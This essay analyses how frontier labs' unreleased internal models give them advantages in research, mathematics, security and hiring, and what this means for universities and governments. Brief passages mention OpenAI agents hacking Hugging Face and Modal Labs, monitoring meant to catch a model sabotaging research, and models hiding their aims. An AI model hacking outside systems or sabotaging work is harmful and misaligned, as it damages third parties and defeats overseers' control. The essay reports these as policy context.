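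Nobody knows how much useful ability each drop in loss brings, and the sevenfold figure doesn't measure how much more capable OpenAI's models are becoming or how much faster its researchers work. The old rate of 0.022 a year was also unusually slow. At that rate, the 0.08 fall in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have taken more than three and a half years. Either OpenAI's base models improved little for long periods after GPT-4, or some of the later ones were smaller.

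gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, gives an explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pre-training. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of human research at once and use computing power it hadn't been able to exploit before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described that spring's new model, known as Spud, in similar terms. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. I find it persuasive for the first drop, since the timing fits so well. It would be less convincing if loss kept falling this quickly through 2027, after OpenAI had used up its backlog.

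The capability indexes also show no matching break in the trend. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). A model can often solve a harder problem by writing more before it answers, which raises its benchmark scores but doesn't affect its loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

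Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, where models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A lab's models could therefore improve greatly without any change in their loss. And because OpenAI tests its models on its own code, outsiders can't use OpenAI's loss figures to tell whether the company is ahead of Anthropic.

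Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training, like the one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027. If unreleased models produced those advances, the labs with those models would gain far more from early access than they have so far.

### An illustration of how a lead could grow

A toy model shows how a difference in access could become a growing lead. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured most of its inputs. Suppose a lab with an internal model works at 2.0 times the old pace, while rivals who rely on public models work at 1.5 times. After a year, the lab has made 24 months of old-pace progress and its rivals have made 18, so its lead has grown by six months:

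growth of lead = (insiders' pace − rivals' pace) × time

Rivals working at 1.5 times the old pace would need four months to cover that distance. The result depends almost entirely on how fast the rivals are:

| Insiders' pace | Rivals' pace | Growth of the lead in a year, in old-pace progress | Time rivals need to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 6 months | 4 months |
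| 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 months | 1.3 months |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | None | None |

A rival's pace of 1.5 is probably too low if the only difference is that it gets each model a little later. Suppose new models raise the pace of research steadily from 1.0 to 2.0 over a year. A rival that gets them two months late, about the average gap between Anthropic's internal and public models, would work at a pace only 0.17 below that of the lab with early access. That lab's lead would grow by about two months a year. The difference in pace would reach 0.5 only if the rival got the models six months late.

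The lead could also compound. If research moves at twice the old pace, progress that used to take two months takes one. If the rival's tools fell another month behind, they would be three months old. The lead would then grow by about three months in the second year, assuming the pace of research kept rising at the same rate. That is slow compared with the scenarios in which one lab leaves all the others behind, but the lead would grow faster if the gap were longer or the pace rose more quickly.

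Early access may also take time to help the lab. dprkay expects a fairly long delay between a model becoming available and having an effect. Staff have to learn what it does well, and improvements they discover may have to wait for a training run that starts months later. If the lab releases the model to the public in the meantime, rivals can start learning to use it too.

### What would shrink the lead

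In the toy model, better AI directly speeds up every lab's progress, but experiments also need chips. A lab with the best model and too few chips may progress no faster than a rival with an older model and more chips. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. AI can also ease a shortage of chips by making training more efficient. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, one commentator says that such gains appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

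Ideas also spread to rivals. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's losses would give competitors a clearer view of its position. Knowing that a large improvement is possible can help a rival decide where to look, even though a loss figure doesn't show how OpenAI achieved it. A published method helps much more. If rivals in the toy model could copy half of the leader's extra progress, the lead would grow by three months in a year instead of six.

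Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, including which ideas failed. Their new lab can skip testing those ideas, which saves time and computing power. These moves limit how long a lab can keep an advantage that consists of a few good ideas, but they do less to help rivals catch up if the advantage is the internal model itself.

The most important limit is that the leading rivals use unreleased models of their own, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to rely on what the other sells. If Anthropic works at 2.0 times the old pace and OpenAI at 1.9, Anthropic's lead grows by little more than a month in a year. The toy model's 1.5 is a better guess for a university group or small company that relies on public models, and even that may be too high because such groups have far fewer chips.

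## Who gains and who loses while a model stays inside

A frontier lab can respond to a competitor's unreleased model with one of its own, but mathematicians, hospitals, small companies and most governments have to wait. How much they lose depends on whether the work they wanted the model for is still worth doing when they get access.

### Mathematics from models that mathematicians couldn't use

The effect is easiest to see in mathematics, because the labs publish their results and outsiders can check them. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 1 September the company heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. It set AI agents to work on all the prize problems still open. By OpenAI's account, quoted by the software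 developer Willison, the agents took about 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. By 21 September the same model had solved more than 100 other long-standing problems.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly all the manuscripts came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The public still couldn't use the model when Mills wrote about it in late November, almost three months after its training began.

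Anthropic's internal models also produced major results. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Williams and Josh Alman (2026), gives faster methods for two standard problems in computing. The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. Researchers had assumed that no method could be much faster than the textbook ones, and had used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard. An internal Claude model found the proof that the assumption was wrong. The discovery matters much more to theorists than to programmers, because the number of steps for 3SUM falls only from about n² to n^1.9992, a saving of about 1% for a million numbers.

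Later that month, an internal Claude model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is more than 250,000 pages long, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Alpöge published it as millions of lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

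Some important results came from public models. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another long-standing problem. In *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, Hammersley (2026) points out that Alpöge still had an advantage over university mathematicians because he worked at a company with the most advanced models and tools.

### How the labs chose problems and collaborators

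OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. The Navier–Stokes effort, by contrast, began with a rumour about other people's progress. This should worry mathematicians who are close to solving a famous problem, because a lab that hears about their work can put thousands of hours of machine effort into the same question within days. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the origins of the Navier–Stokes proof circulated among mathematicians before the announcement. OpenAI denied all the allegations.

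Anthropic approached only Williams and Alman about the 3SUM proof, which upset some of their colleagues. Both had relevant expertise and did substantial work. They removed unnecessary parts of the model's proof, added missing citations, and replaced a method that relied on random choices with one that didn't. But other specialists could have done this too, and the company alone decided who would first see one of the field's most important results.

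Williams has since argued that the internal model wasn't necessary. She had suggested the key approach to her students years earlier, and one of them had written notes on it by 2023. She says two prompts to one of Anthropic's public models would have been enough, given those notes and two older papers. This is good evidence that the public models were strong, but she knew by then which notes and papers to supply, while an outsider in September would have had to guess.

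### The Fields medallists' objection

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration on 11 September against the labs' push to solve famous problems as a test of their models. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) explains that the signatories skipped a longer consultation because the matter was urgent. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

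The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems. According to a Chinese news report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they value famous problems as landmarks because whoever solves one has usually found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discuss and simplify that idea until students can learn it, which may take decades. A lab that only wants the answer can announce it before anyone has extracted the idea or credited earlier work, and the medallists say this has already caused serious disputes over attribution and plagiarism. They also worry about students, who learn to do research by working on problems.

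Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of proof and understanding have always changed. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb, and a "village of mathematicians" can interpret a machine's proof in the same way.

Much of the medallists' complaint would still apply if everyone had the same model. Open problems would be solved even faster, and students would be no better off. Wider access would mainly change who chooses the problems, makes the discoveries, and receives the credit.

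The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a group of nine mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, makes the complaint about access more directly. AGMAI says that OpenAI approached some of the members about an advisory board, and that they decided to form an independent group instead. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that no company pays the members or restricts what they say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

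AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. Constantin quotes its warning that the practice could create a "two-tier system", in which labs advance faster than other mathematicians can follow. The mathematician Capucci (2026) summarises another of its points, that labs would help more by giving all mathematicians fair access to frontier models.

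In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI disagrees about stopping, arguing that it has to test internal models on mathematics and science to build better tools for those fields. It also says it is working to release the model responsibly. Testing is a good reason to try some hard problems, but it hardly requires trying 4,000 of them before anyone else can use the model.

### Public proofs from a private model

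Mathematicians waiting for access to a model can still benefit from its published proofs, which anyone can read, teach or build on. A lab that discovers a better way to train models can keep it secret, so OpenAI's mathematics is much more widely useful than most of what labs do with unreleased models. OpenAI also promised to fund workshops and conferences on AI results. Alongside *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier set of results from a then unreleased model, it offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. The offer reduces inequality between rich and poor universities, but everyone who accepts it still uses an older model than OpenAI's staff do.

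The proofs are also hard to use until people understand them. Anthropic's paper on the Exponential Time Hypothesis has a label disclosing that humans understand "some parts" of it. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Three faulty papers out of 722 would be a very good record if there were no others, but many of the remaining papers had no computer-checked version at the time.

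AGMAI surveyed mathematicians and received more than 600 replies before recommending how labs should publish such work. It asked labs to disclose the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost, and how many comparable problems the model had failed to solve, and to put the papers in an archive that no AI lab controls. OpenAI followed some of this advice. It published the number of problems attempted and estimates of the computing power used, but released only ten summaries of the model's reasoning and put the papers in its own online repository. It said it was still looking at archives run by the mathematical community.

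### Who gets the credit

By custom, mathematicians who put their names on a paper understand its argument, have checked it themselves and take responsibility for it. The labs' papers often don't fit this custom. The paper on the Exponential Time Hypothesis names Anthropic, a company, as its author. Alpöge wrote that he discovered the Riemann proof "working with Claude". Williams and Alman wrote on the first page of their paper that they hadn't come up with the proof.

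Universities use credit for solving problems to decide whom to hire. A student who spends three years on a problem may miss out on a first job if a lab solves it in an afternoon with a model the student couldn't buy. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarises a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, recommends that departments change what they reward and prioritise funding for students and early-career researchers. It also favours long-term partnerships with the labs, as long as mathematicians guide them.

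In Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), Alice Barbora Tumpach, a mathematician affiliated with Lille University who has no professional AI account, suggests that every paper disclose the resources its author had, including AI. A hiring committee could then tell a mathematician with modest tools from one with an unreleased model and a huge computing budget.

AI might still make mathematics fairer. An anonymous American mathematician argues in *Could AI Help Mathematics Escape the Meritocracy Trap?* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that opportunities in the field were deeply unequal long before AI, and that the new tools could help change this. A student far from any leading department can now ask a model questions that used to require a famous supervisor. In *Mathematics and the LLM*, Gualtieri (2026) also welcomes the tools but thinks the leading American labs want to privatise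 all scientific research and sell it back by subscription. For now, the labs publish proofs openly, which counts against that charge. The charge would look stronger if they began to withhold useful results.

### Defenders outside the first group

In security, organisations that get a model early can use it to fix their systems before attackers have anything similar. AI Frontiers called this period an "adaptation buffer" in 2025, months before Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview.

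A hospital outside the selected group benefits when a partner repairs software they both use. But nobody has used the model to check the hospital's own booking system, or the old program that runs its scanners. Updates can also make slow organisations less safe, because attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed. A small firm that takes three months to install an update could be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

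People with early access can also find weaknesses in the cryptography that everyone relies on. In July Anthropic published two results obtained with a Mythos model the public couldn't use. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, describes one as an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other as a better attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Because Anthropic published the results, engineers everywhere could take them into account. An intelligence agency or criminal group that found them with the same model would have had good reason to keep them secret.

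Nobody knows how much harm the wait has caused. To measure it, someone would have to identify break-ins at excluded organisations and show that the model would have found the flaw in time.

### Customers, partners and investors

Many companies build products on models they buy from a lab. If the lab enters their market, it can use a better model than the one it sells them. This already happens in AI development, where Anthropic's filters send some customers' questions about AI research to an older model while its own staff use the newest one for the same kind of work. AI Frontiers explains that a lab has little reason to give competitors a tool that would speed up their research.

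University mathematicians who pay for ChatGPT are in a similar position, since OpenAI has competed with them using a model it doesn't sell. Neither example shows that a lab has used an unreleased model to take over a customer's ordinary business, such as accounting software. Such takeovers could become more likely if labs adopt the proposal Mills describes, to keep their strongest models in-house and sell only products built with them. Every software company that relies on the public models would then face a competitor with better ones.

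Favoured partners have a smaller advantage. Some customers tested Fable 5 before its launch, and many Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview for weeks before the public knew it existed. A company that knows what a new model can do, and roughly when it will arrive, can start redesigning its product while its competitors have to wait until launch day. It can also avoid hiring people for work the model will soon do.

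Advance knowledge could also be valuable to investors. Anthropic's shares rose sharply on the day Amodei disclosed the delay to its next training run. An employee who knew that a new model would replace some kind of software could sell shares in the companies that make it, which would be harder to detect than trading in the lab's own shares. The leaked letter from the fund Situational Awareness contained detailed estimates of Anthropic's internal use, which shows that investors value such information. But neither the share price nor the letter is evidence that anyone traded or placed bets on inside knowledge.

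### What one task can cost

Even with the same model, a subscriber can't use nearly as much of it as a lab can. In November the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI both cost $40 per million output tokens. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, uses an estimate from SemiAnalysis to put the most that a $200-a-month plan allows at roughly 60 million output tokens a month. The table compares this with what two research efforts used:

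| Use | Output tokens | Value at $40 per million | Months of a fully used $200 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 plan for one month | About 60 million | About $2,400 | 1 |
| Anthropic's August result on the Riemann zeta function | 31 million | $1,240 | About half |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | 130 billion | $5.2 million | About 2,200 |
| All the problems OpenAI tried in that effort | 300 billion | $12 million | 5,000 |

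The dollar values are list prices for public models, so they show what an outsider would have to pay, not what the labs spent.

Parekh calculates that Anthropic's August project used ten times as many tokens as a subscriber could in the same 36 hours. That somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the 31 million tokens Anthropic reports were used over two sessions and the 36 hours cover only the second. An employee with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas without success, then coordinated about 60 copies of itself and found a new result about the zeta function, though not the proof that followed in November. A subscriber could have afforded those tokens but did not have access to the model.

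Money would have been a barrier to the Navier–Stokes work even if the model had been public. One subscriber would have needed about 180 years to use as many tokens as OpenAI's agents used in 88 hours.

Most of OpenAI's October results were far cheaper, each costing the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But the company could also afford failed attempts at the other 3,600 problems. If every attempt had taken three hours, the whole set would have taken 12,000 hours, or 500 days of continuous use. A mathematician who doesn't know in advance which problem the model can solve has to pay for the failures too. Willison (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's August results, for which the company gave the cost of the solutions but not the number of failed attempts. He also notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens for its cryptography work, more than many university researchers could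 spend on a single project.

### Countries outside the United States

All 11 launch partners Anthropic named for Mythos Preview are headquartered in the United States, though Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. Until October, only some vetted American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a bank in Brazil or a hospital in Poland had to defend itself with a public or open-weight model. When the US government had Fable 5 withdrawn in June, foreign customers also lost the public version, though they had no vote in US elections.

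Some allied governments had limited access for testing. Britain's AI Security Institute tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch, which gave British officials an early idea of what the model could do. But this access didn't allow the country's health service to use the model to search its own software for flaws.

AI Frontiers describes unreleased models as America's "greatest technological advantage" and wants the government to help protect them from theft by China and Russia. On this view, restricting access is partly meant to keep the best models from some countries. But the restriction also affects friendly countries, which can turn to Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 instead. A foreign company that adopts such a model while it waits may not switch back.

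### A short wait or a lasting lead

People who aren't worried about the gap expect the wait to be short and the eventual price to be low. If the cost of a given capability keeps falling 13-fold a year, the $5.2 million of tokens behind the Navier–Stokes proof would cost $400,000 after one year, about $31,000 after two and about $2,400 after three. One month of a $200 plan would then cover it, if the plan still included tokens worth as much as it does today. This is a strong argument for someone who wants help with a tax return or a program for a small shop, because the task will still be there when a better model arrives and the user will pay much less for it.

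The argument is weaker where being first matters. Only one person or company can be first to prove a theorem, patent a drug or win most of a new market, and cheaper access later doesn't change who was first. The winner can also use the money or reputation to get ahead in the next contest. In mathematics, a lab with a new model can try thousands of open problems and solve the easiest ones before outsiders have a chance.

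These advantages don't always last. A published proof raises new questions that anyone can work on, and a company with an early lead can still lose to a better product. But a student who needs a result this year can't wait three years for the price to fall. The lab could help that student by giving outside mathematicians the model before working through its own list of problems, though it would then have to share the discoveries and the publicity.

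## Where AI experts work and what follows for research and government

A lab could give university mathematicians its newest model in a day, but the experience of building one is harder to share. People without that experience can use a frontier model well but will struggle to judge whether the lab tested it properly or what its successor might do. Most people with that experience work for the labs, so universities and governments have to compete for them or rely on the labs' advice.

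### From universities to companies

In 2013 Google bought a start-up that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had built out of a laboratory at the University of Toronto. Hinton and two graduate students joined Google, and many other academics later moved to industry. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from about 20% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021.

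Industry's share of new PhDs has fallen since 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from the university's institute for human-centred AI, charts the first jobs of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada:

| Year | Industry | Universities | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

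These shares leave out graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else. With those people included, industry took 63% in 2024.

Stanford HAI thinks these figures are evidence against a brain drain from universities. Universities did take nearly all of the recent growth, but companies hired as many new PhDs as before. The table also records only first jobs, so a graduate who spends two years at a university and then joins a company lab still counts as an academic.

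In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) used US employment records to follow the careers of 42,000 researchers who had published AI papers over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer other than a university or college, including hospitals and banks. About 70% of those who left academia were still outside it five years later.

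Academics under 40 began moving to large, long-established companies more often after 2017, the year Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Their moves to smaller or younger firms stayed flat. The records end in 2021, so they don't cover the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT.

Companies dominate model building even more than they dominate AI employment. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models from 2025, using a list that Epoch AI selects by hand. Companies made 87 of them, a university made one, and the rest came from collaborations and other organisations. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

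### How few people have trained a frontier model

Stanford HAI counted about 220,000 AI experts in the United States in 2025, using a definition that covers almost anyone who has published or invented something in the field. It includes a hospital scientist who trains a small model to read scans but may know no more about building Claude than other customers do. Akcigit and colleagues counted only people who had published more in AI than in any other field, and found about 18,000 of them in American industry in 2011–2021.

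The frontier labs are much smaller. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026), an item from an online news digest, puts Anthropic at roughly 5,000 employees in June 2026. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of staff, but still far fewer than Google DeepMind. Comparisons are rough because a company like Google may not count its lawyers and office staff as AI employees, while OpenAI's total includes them.

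Many lab employees have never trained a model. They sell models, run the offices or help customers use the models, and Epoch AI found that recent growth in the labs' job advertisements was concentrated in technical roles helping customers. OpenAI's early size gives a better idea of how many people training requires. In February 2023, six months after it finished pre-training GPT-4, the company had only 375 employees, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Anthropic began that year with 85.

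The labs have grown enormously since then, and several other companies have trained frontier models. I would guess that a few thousand people worldwide have worked directly on training one, and that only a few hundred have been responsible for a large part of the process. Studies based on published papers can't test this guess, because they leave out engineers who joined a lab without ever publishing.

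### Why they work at the labs

Studying how large models learn requires a great many chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* names five labs at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and the AI division of SpaceX. Google DeepMind probably had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A university group that had the chips would still need engineers to spread a model across thousands of them and handle chip failures.

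Pay has also drawn top researchers away from universities. Akcigit and colleagues found that the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, after adjusting for inflation. Pay for the best-paid 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000 over the same period. The gap is much smaller for ordinary researchers. Between 2011 and 2021, men in AI earned an average of $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities.

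Top offers have since become far larger. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026). When a scarce skill has few employers, wages are normally held down, a danger that Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* mentions. So far, competition among the labs has prevented this for the best-known researchers.

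Secrecy also draws people to AI labs, because they can learn some things only by working there. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew how best to balance a model's size against the amount of training data before DeepMind published the rule in 2022. Buck and Anders estimate that becoming a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the company's chief executive, even though labs keep some projects secret from their own staff.

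The labs can also offer recruits access to their unreleased models. Buck and Anders list access to the newest models for research among the advantages of working at a lab. A mathematician who watched the labs solve hundreds of open problems in 2026 has a reason to join one, and that reason gets stronger as the internal models improve. It is hard to know how many people join for this reason, since the labs also offer more money and more chips.

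Companies find many of their recruits through open research. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares people whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference with similar people whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. Universities therefore train researchers and also publish the work that brings them to companies' attention.

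### What companies stop publishing

Researchers publish much less after they move from academia to industry. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who went into industry with academics who moved to another university. Three years later, the first group was writing about 65% fewer papers a year relative to the second, and earning 63% more. Few of them had patents before, so although they were also receiving over six times as many, their chance of getting one rose by only six percentage points. People who choose industry may care less about publishing to begin with, but the two groups' output had followed similar trends before they moved.

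Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that researchers tend to publish less novel and less influential work after moving to industry. They may not have become less inventive, since labs have good reason to withhold their best methods and may be publishing only their less important work. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 of 2024, while their share of notable models kept growing.

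Universities still write 68% of AI papers and companies only 11%, but little academic research can examine how a frontier lab trains its models. Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the 2023 study, told MIT Sloan that academics were getting "priced out". The article raises the concern that research which serves the public but earns no profit will suffer.

This matters more for some questions than for others. Buck and Anders say most of what they know about the risk of misaligned AI doesn't depend on the details of a lab's methods, and outsiders can run many experiments on open-weight models. But very little is publicly known about how the leading labs do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. A researcher studying whether a model could be hiding its aims would want to know how that training interacts with the reinforcement learning that makes the model more capable. Research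 can also go out of date before it is finished if the labs have moved on to a different kind of model.

Outsiders have trouble checking the labs' claims too. In 2025 developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it fully open for only four. Suppose a lab announces that a new training method has made its model more honest. A university team can ask the model thousands of questions and measure how often it lies, but the team can't train a version without the new method to see whether the method was responsible. The problem seems to be getting worse. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that major AI companies' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in a year.

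### Governments with few experts of their own

Only nine of the new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to work for a government in 2024, too few to staff a serious testing team for each of the leading labs. Governments can also hire people later in their careers, and not every good regulator needs a doctorate in AI.

The shortage affects how governments make rules. David Sacks attributed the draft bill he criticised in October to Anthropic, and the most detailed outline of a federal law came from Anthropic's chief executive. Companies in every industry lobby, and they often have information that legislators need. With AI, it is hard to find someone equally well informed who can say where the company is wrong. An engineer who could explain whether a waiting period would work probably owns shares in a company that would have to observe it.

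Officials also have to judge the evidence that companies send them. If a lab reports that its monitoring would catch a model sabotaging research, a civil servant needs to know what kinds of sabotage the lab didn't test for. Someone who has built a monitoring system is much more likely to notice which kinds are missing.

Three public bodies do most of this work for Britain, the United States and the European Union:

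- **The UK's AI Security Institute** had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It tests some models before launch by agreement with the labs.
- **The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation** belongs to NIST, the federal standards agency. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that year to give it access to models before and after release.
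- **The EU AI Office** had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office has to oversee much more than frontier models. European rules rely heavily on documents that the companies write themselves.

These figures predate the rapid progress of 2026 and don't measure quite the same things, but none of the three bodies had resources close to a lab's. Meta's reported offer to a single researcher works out to $62.5 million a year, about 70% of the British institute's annual budget.

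Small teams can still do useful work. The British and American bodies jointly measured how far the Chinese model Kimi K3 was behind American models at cyberattacks. They didn't need any company's permission because Kimi K3's weights were public. With a closed model, they depend on the time and access the lab allows. The British institute had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, while METR's team worked inside Anthropic for almost three months.

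### Staff who can leave

Having most experts in a few companies also has advantages. Frontier labs can more easily agree on a safety standard or a slowdown when there are only a handful of them and many of their researchers know each other. Inspectors would also have fewer companies to visit. A world in which hundreds of organisations could train a frontier model would be more equal but much harder to supervise.

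Scarcity also gives the experts bargaining power. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, it asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in telling this story, but it is plausible, because a rival that has lost several of the few people it wants will try to find out why. The same bargaining power could work against safety if the best researchers preferred whichever lab moved fastest.

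Researchers can also leave to start their own companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later started Safe Superintelligence. These departures spread knowledge to more companies, but more slowly than news coverage suggests. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that contracts often stop people from joining a competitor for 6 to 12 months. It estimates that the start-up Reflection AI has roughly 320 employees, including two founders from DeepMind but few other identifiable senior researchers from the leading labs. Start-ups also need chips, so many founders depend on large technology companies for money or computing power.

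Anthropic's employees, other than its founders, will receive a special class of shares that can vote on "certain limited matters", according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) the company filed in October to sell shares to the public. A separate founders' share carries 50.1% of the votes on most ordinary matters. An independent trust elects the majority of the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The staff vote could therefore strengthen the founders' control, or limit it if the employees refused to support them.

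### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller labs. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the number passed 1,200 the next day, and Willison later reported 1,324.

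The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, in which its agents also hacked another company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its own training because of the attack.

The letter is good evidence that concern about the pace of development was widespread inside the labs, including among people who knew the unreleased models. It is much weaker evidence that employees can restrain their companies, because their bosses agreed with them. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a statement from OpenAI that it hoped to contribute to such work under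 the government's leadership. The signatories asked Washington to act and did not threaten to stop working if their employers carried on. They were also a minority of the workforce, since Anthropic alone had about 5,000 employees.

In another letter, nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on how it could use their AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the Pentagon had just declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The employees were asking their companies to give up business that a competitor had already lost, which is a much harder request to grant.

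After the July letter, the labs slowed down in some ways. In October, Anthropic told investors, on Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, that it would not pace development on its own and that the whole industry had to do it. But a month later, it postponed its next training run by at least six weeks. Employees may have influenced that decision, but so may the summer's security incidents and the chief executive's views.

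Staff would have the most influence if many of them were prepared to leave at once, as long as the company still needed them.

### What public programmes have achieved

Several governments have built computing centres that researchers can use without joining a company. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began its National AI Research Resource pilot, which has given several hundred projects access to chips, data and models. In July 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's generation. Google DeepMind probably had between 180 and 460 times as much computing power as Isambard-AI that year.

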